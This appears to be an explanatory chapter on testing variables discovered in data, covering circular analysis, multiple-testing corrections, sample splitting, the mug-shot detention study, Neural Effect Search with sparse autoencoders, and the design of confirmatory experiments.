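Checking a proposed concept can expose a misleading feature label, but it cannot reveal a concept that the SAE never learned. Paulo and Belrose's results suggest that such omissions are common. Training several SAEs with different starting weights would find more of the missing concepts, although in their experiments the ninth SAE still added many features that the other eight lacked.

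## Testing a variable that was found in the data

An algorithm that searches thousands of features will always return a strongest one, even if none of them matters. Suppose a treatment does nothing, and a researcher uses an SAE with 10,000 unrelated features to compare 200 recordings from treated animals with 200 from untreated ones. For each feature, she calculates the difference between the two groups' averages. The standard error of each difference is 0.1 standard deviations, but the largest of the 10,000 differences will be about 0.4. If she tests that feature on the same recordings, she will get a p-value below 0.0001, even though the expected difference in new recordings is zero.

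Neuroscientists call this mistake circular analysis or double dipping, and Kriegeskorte and colleagues warned about it in 2009. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* gives an example in which a manipulation has no overall effect on a population of neurons. The researchers then group the neurons by their activity before the manipulation and find that the quiet ones became more active and the active ones quieter. Chance can produce this pattern, because a neuron that happened to be unusually quiet during the first measurement will usually be closer to its average in the second.

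People can double dip without noticing. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* describes researchers who alternate for months between "preliminary" plots and "preliminary" tests until they lose track of which came first.

### Ten thousand tests

A test at the 5% level gives a false positive in one out of 20 cases where there is no effect. Testing 10,000 features that have no effect will yield about 500 false positives. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each feature needs a p-value below 0.05/10,000 = 0.000005. The chance of even one false positive is then at most 5%.

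To have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect with a test this strict, the researcher needs about 3.7 times as many recordings as she would need to test a single feature.

The correction also doesn't stop the effects that pass it from being overestimated. Suppose the treatment's true effect on one feature is 0.2 standard deviations. With a standard error of 0.1, an estimate has to reach about 0.46 to pass the corrected threshold. This would happen in about one in 200 studies, and the published effect would be more than twice the true one.

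### Splitting the data

The usual alternative is to search for a variable in one part of the data (the training set) and test it in the rest (the test set). *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (Egami, Fong and colleagues, 2018) recommends a random 50/50 split by default. The researcher can try as many variables as she likes in the training set, but she can use the test set only once. If she revises the variable after seeing the test results, she needs new data. Even preliminary steps such as cleaning the text must leave out the test set. The paper also suggests that a survey firm or other third party could hold it back.

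Testing on half the data makes the standard error about 41% larger. The search also uses less data, so it may miss the right variable. The researcher has to choose how to split the data before she knows which variable she will test, which makes it hard to calculate how much data the test will need.

If the candidates form a fixed list, splitting the data can be less likely to detect a real effect than testing every candidate on all the data with a Bonferroni correction. Suppose one of 10,000 features has a real effect of 5.7 standard errors in the full dataset. The corrected test would detect it about 86% of the time. Picking the ten strongest features in one half and testing those in the other, again with a correction, would detect it only about 67% of the time.

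Most discovery does not start from a fixed list of candidate variables. Someone who reads documents, tries several clustering methods and renames the groups has no definite number of tests by which to divide the significance threshold. Splitting the data still works because the test set played no part in the search.

### Outcomes that depend on the random assignment

Egami and colleagues give a second reason to fix a variable before estimating its effect. Their codebook function, g, maps each text to a variable made up of a few categories or numbers. The function might be a set of instructions for human readers or a trained model. In CFL's terms, the text is the micro-variable and g(text) is the macro-variable.

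In their example, four people answer an open question after an experimenter has treated some of them:

| | Topic if treated | Topic if untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | Candidates' morals | Taxes |
| Person 2 | Candidates' morals | Taxes |
| Person 3 | Polarization | Immigration |
| Person 4 | Polarization | Immigration |

If persons 1 and 2 are randomly assigned to the treatment, the answers mention only morals and immigration, so a researcher who builds her categories from them will have two. If persons 1 and 3 are assigned to it instead, she will see all four topics. Whether "taxes" is one of her outcomes therefore depends on the assignment, even though the answers contain no noise.

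Learning the outcome categories, g, from the same data used to estimate the effect undermines the standard theory of experiments. That theory describes how an estimate would vary if the experimenter repeated the random assignment, which makes sense only if the outcome is defined the same way each time. It also assumes that one person's outcome does not depend on another person's treatment, but here the treatment of person 3 can change the categories used to describe person 1. Learning g from separate data and then keeping it fixed solves both problems. A researcher who uses causal feature learning (CFL) should similarly fix the groups of images and recordings before estimating P(E | do(C)) from new cases.

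Egami and colleagues ran another experiment rather than break their own rule. They asked Americans how a man who had entered the country illegally should be punished. They told some respondents that he had served two prison sentences, one for a violent crime, and others that he had never been in prison. In their second experiment, with 1,000 people, they found topics in half of the written answers and labelled the topics "prison", "deport" or "allow to stay". When they applied the topics to the other half, the test set, they realized that some labels were wrong. Changing the labels after seeing the test set would have defeated the purpose of the split, so they recruited another 1,000 people. This time, two researchers labelled the topics independently and agreed on the labels before looking at the test set.

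In the third experiment, people who read about the criminal record wrote more about maximum punishment and deportation. The earlier experiments gave similar results with different topics, which is better evidence than a result from a single test set.

### Faces and jail decisions

In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024) discovered a variable in data and came close to testing its causal effect. They studied how judges in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, decide whether to jail defendants before trial. The judges jailed about 23% of defendants.

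The researchers divided their cases into three parts. They used 22,696 to train their models and 9,604 to report results while they wrote the article. They left the remaining 19,009 untouched until the journal had accepted the article, in case they had adapted their analysis to the second set over many rounds of work. They kept all of a person's arrests in the same part, so a model could not do well just by recognizing someone.

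The search then had five steps:

1. Train a neural network to predict the judge's decision from the defendant's mug shot alone.
2. Use an image generator trained on mug shots to create pairs of synthetic faces that are as similar as possible but differ in predicted risk.
3. Show the pairs to people outside the research team, let them practise guessing which face has the higher predicted risk, and ask them to describe the difference.
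4. Have other people rate the real mug shots for the feature that the first group described.
5. Check whether the ratings are related to the network's predictions and to the judges' decisions.

The network found a real pattern. Detention rates in the top and bottom quarters of its predictions differed by 20.4 percentage points. But the predictions explained only 3.3% of the variation in the judges' decisions, because most of that variation is hard to predict from anything. Known features, such as age, race, skin tone and apparent trustworthiness, explained 1.6%. Controlling for these features and for people's guesses about whom a judge would jail reduced the coefficient on the network's prediction only from 0.70 to 0.62.

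These controls matter because a search can also rediscover existing knowledge. *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* extends the idea of circular analysis to include such rediscovery.

Step 2 resembles CFL's manipulator function but adds a generator to keep the images realistic. Without the generator, changing pixels along the network's gradient produced images that no longer looked like faces. In a trial run with age as the hidden feature, participants picked the older face 97.8% of the time, and 81.5% of their descriptions mentioned age or hair colour.

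For detention risk, 54 people each saw 50 pairs. Their accuracy was little better than chance at first but reached 67% after 30 pairs. Nearly 40% named a feature the researchers call "well-groomed". The researchers then trained a new network on jailed and released defendants who were equally well-groomed, and repeated the procedure. Participants named a second feature, "heavy-faced".

Judges more often released defendants who were well-groomed or heavy-faced. Detention rates differed by 5.5 percentage points between the most and least well-groomed quarters, and by 7 points for heavy-facedness. By comparison, people arrested for violent crimes were 4.8 points more likely to go to jail than others. After the journal accepted the article, the researchers repeated the main analyses on the untouched cases and found qualitatively similar results.

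Testing on new cases protects against chance patterns but not against confounding. Judges also hear the police account and see what happens in court, and the data include neither. A defendant who looks dishevelled in a mug shot might also behave erratically at the hearing, and the judge might be responding to the behaviour. Ludwig and Mullainathan found no sign that the features are merely proxies for drug use, mental health or poverty, but they say establishing causation is beyond the scope of their article.

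The researchers ran one experiment that set the feature directly. Participants played the role of a judge and saw criminal records together with faces that the researchers had randomly altered to look more or less well-groomed, or more or less heavy. Participants were more likely to jail defendants whose faces were less well-groomed or less heavy. This is good evidence that appearance can influence such decisions, but the participants were not judges and their decisions were hypothetical.

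### Unexpected effects in randomized trials

The judges study searched for a cause of a known outcome, whereas *Exploratory Causal Inference in SAEnce* (Mencattini, Cadei and Locatello, 2025) starts from a known treatment and searches for its effects. In a randomized trial with ants, for example, biologists film the ants and then decide which behaviours to count, so they will miss any effect of the treatment on a behaviour they didn't count.

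Mencattini and colleagues pass the recordings through a pretrained vision model, train an SAE on its activations, and test whether each feature's average differs between the treated and untreated groups. Because the experimenter assigned the treatment at random, a difference that isn't due to chance is an effect of the treatment. But SAE features rarely respond to only one thing. If the treatment makes ants groom more, a feature that mostly detects something else but responds slightly to grooming will also differ between the groups.

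This problem gets worse with more data. Suppose the treatment shifts a grooming feature by 1 standard deviation and thousands of others by 0.1 because they respond slightly to grooming. With 100 recordings in each group, a shift of 0.1 is 0.7 standard errors, and the test usually misses it. With 10,000 recordings in each group, it is 7 standard errors, which exceeds the 4.6 that a Bonferroni correction for 10,000 tests requires. Mencattini and colleagues prove that, as the sample or the effect grows, the test eventually flags every feature of this kind.

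The treatment does change the features, so these findings are not statistical errors in the strict sense. They become false when someone reads each feature's label as a separate effect. A Bonferroni correction cannot help, because it guards against differences due to chance.

The researchers' solution, Neural Effect Search, finds effects one at a time:

1. Test every feature with a Bonferroni correction.
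2. Keep the significant feature with the largest effect.
3. Test the remaining features again, comparing treated and untreated cases only where the features already kept have the same values.
4. Repeat until no other feature is significant.

An invented example shows why step 3 works. Suppose the treatment raises the share of clips with grooming from 20% to 60%. A feature labelled "ants touching" is active in 30% of clips with grooming and 10% of the others, whether or not the ants received the treatment. Overall, it is active in 22% of treated clips and 14% of untreated ones, so the treatment seems to increase touching. The difference disappears if we compare treated and untreated clips only among those with grooming, or only among those without it.

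The method needs a feature that tracks grooming closely. If the feature tracks it poorly, clips with the same value can still differ in how often they show grooming, so some of the false difference remains. Comparing cases by something the treatment has changed can also create new bias. Mencattini and colleagues prove that their method finds the right features in large samples, but only if the SAE already separates the effects almost completely. They call this their strongest assumption.

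The first test of Neural Effect Search used photographs of celebrities, in simulated trials where the treatment affected two attributes, such as hats and glasses. As the samples grew, the standard tests found both effects but also returned more and more irrelevant features. Neural Effect Search largely avoided these irrelevant features. Even when set to return exactly two features, the standard tests usually found the stronger effect and missed the other.

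The real trial had only 44 videos of ants, so the researchers dropped the Bonferroni correction. The method returned two of the SAE's 4,608 features. One was the feature that best matched grooming, which earlier studies had found that the treatment affects. The other matched a black mark in the background. By chance, all the videos showing this mark were of ants that had received the same treatment.

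The treatment did not cause the mark. Random assignment balances such details on average, but not necessarily in 44 videos. Mencattini and colleagues consider it a strength that the method found the mark, since experts can then dismiss the mark or improve the next experiment. That is reasonable for a visible mark, but if the irrelevant feature had been a subtle difference in how one batch of ants moved, an expert might have accepted it as a biological effect.

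Without a correction, 4,608 independent features with no effect would produce about 230 false findings at the 5% level. The search may have stopped at two because many features were correlated or rarely active, or because so few videos were left to compare after the second step. The result doesn't show that the uncorrected search is reliable. The researchers recommend using the method only as a "rescue system" before a conventional study, to find hypotheses that experts may have missed.

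The Neural Effect Search paper also criticizes CFL for committing to a single grouping of outcomes. In the ant trial, which has only two conditions, CFL's proportional rule would group clips by how much more likely they are with the treatment than without it. A clip with grooming and a clip with the black mark could have the same ratio and end up in the same group. Neural Effect Search keeps them separate, which made it easy to recognize the grooming as a biological effect and the black mark as an accident.

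### Text as a treatment

An experimenter can assign whole texts at random, but she usually wants to know the effect of one feature. In an example from Egami and colleagues, readers rate a candidate after seeing a random biography, which may mention military service. The effect of "military service" is well defined only if biographies with the same value of the variable get the same ratings on average. Fong and Grimmer call this condition sufficiency. It could fail if one biography adds that the candidate was dishonourably discharged, much as it does for total cholesterol.

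*Discovering influential text using convolutional neural networks* (2024) lists Fong and Grimmer's conditions, one of which is that any influential feature the model has missed must be independent of the features it has found. If biographies that mention the army also tend to describe leadership, and the model has no feature for leadership, the estimate for military service will include some of the effect of leadership, even if the biographies are assigned at random.

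Researchers often try to hold the rest of the text constant by comparing texts with similar embeddings, which are lists of numbers a language model uses to summarize a text. *The Confounder Trap* (2026) examines a problem with this method, which requires that texts with the same embedding can either have the feature or lack it. If the embedding records whether a biography mentions the army, two biographies with the same embedding can't differ in that respect, so the comparison is impossible.

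*Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) combines two remedies. It steers an SAE feature while a language model writes, to produce versions of a text that differ mainly in one concept, and then measures how strongly the concept appears in each version. This measurement is essential because Wu and colleagues' tests showed that steering works poorly for some concepts. The method also removes the concept from the embeddings before using them as controls.

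A text can also be a confounder, for instance when the content of a paper affects both how reviewers treat it and whether it is accepted. *Exploring Sparse Autoencoders in Text-Based Causal Confounding Adjustment* (2026) uses sparse autoencoder features to adjust for such confounding. In tests with yes-or-no confounders, this method recovered effects more accurately than the alternatives. The effects were simulated so the answers could be checked, but the tests don't show how well the method handles real texts.

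### Names that claim too much

A discovered variable is a function, such as a classifier or a direction in a network. Its name is a separate claim about what the function measures, and a broad name can make a narrow finding sound more important. Egami and colleagues describe this as a tension between theoretical interest and "label fidelity", meaning how well a label matches the texts it covers.

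"Well-groomed" may be too broad a name, because judges may mainly respond to beards. The words that participants used most often to describe the altered faces included "shaved", "shorter", "moustache" and "scruffy". Research assistants then grouped these comments into broader categories. The later ratings cannot show which feature judges respond to, because people probably rate clean-shaven men as better groomed, so either feature would correlate with the judges' decisions. Two people's ratings of the same face also had a correlation of only 0.14. Averaging about 11 ratings per face, as in the second set of cases, raises the reliability to roughly 0.64, but the low agreement suggests that people interpret "well-groomed" differently.

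The grooming feature in the ant trial fits its name even less closely. It was the best match for grooming among all 4,608 features, but its F1 score was only 0.398 out of 1. This score combines the share of grooming clips that a feature finds with the share of its detections that are correct. If the two shares were equal, the feature would miss about 60% of grooming clips, and about 60% of its detections would be wrong. Mencattini and colleagues accept that they would need more labels before treating the feature's response to the treatment as an effect on grooming.

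Language models can quickly suggest names for variables, but someone still has to check them. In *Causal Inference on Outcomes Learned from Text*, Modarressi, Spiess and Venugopal (2025) use a language model to propose how the documents of treated and untreated people differ. They then use separate data to test whether the difference is real and human labels to test whether the description is right. They also estimate how much of the treatment's effect the descriptions leave out, to avoid treating the first good description as complete.

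### Designing the confirmatory experiment

Before collecting new data, the researcher should fix the classifier, write a definition that other people can apply, and state which outcome she expects to change. She then has to manipulate the variable in several ways, because a single altered face could affect decisions through some incidental feature of that image. If many different ways of making a face look well-groomed have the same effect, the variable is less likely to be ambiguous.

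She should also independently vary the features behind the closest rival explanations. For the judges study, she could create faces with and without beards and make each look either tidy or untidy. If tidiness matters only when it involves removing a beard, "well-groomed" is the wrong name for the variable. People who don't know the hypothesis should check that the altered faces differ in tidiness and not in apparent age, health or wealth.

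The sample has to be large enough to detect an effect smaller than the one that prompted the experiment. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 5.5 percentage points in detention rates, a researcher would need about 920 independent decisions in each group. If the true difference were half as large, she would need about 3,700 in each group.

Finally, the people or animals in the experiment should be the ones the claim is about. Judges could decide hypothetical cases with altered photographs, which would be a stronger test than using members of the public. A field experiment could offer some defendants a shave and clean clothes before their hearings. It would measure real decisions, but the grooming might also change how the defendants behave.

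### When to start from a hypothesis

Searching the data for new variables is worth the effort when the data are rich and existing hypotheses explain little of what can be predicted. Ludwig and Mullainathan's study of mug shots met both conditions, but it required tens of thousands of cases, a custom image generator and more than 190,000 ratings of a single feature.

If theory or earlier work suggests a few candidates that an experimenter can easily vary, testing them directly takes less work and can detect smaller effects with the same data. Suppose 22 of the 44 ant videos came from each condition. A biologist who counted only grooming would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.85 standard deviations. If she instead searched all 4,608 features with a Bonferroni correction, the effect would have to be about 1.6 standard deviations for her to have the same chance. After the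 search, she would still have to watch the videos and count the grooming.
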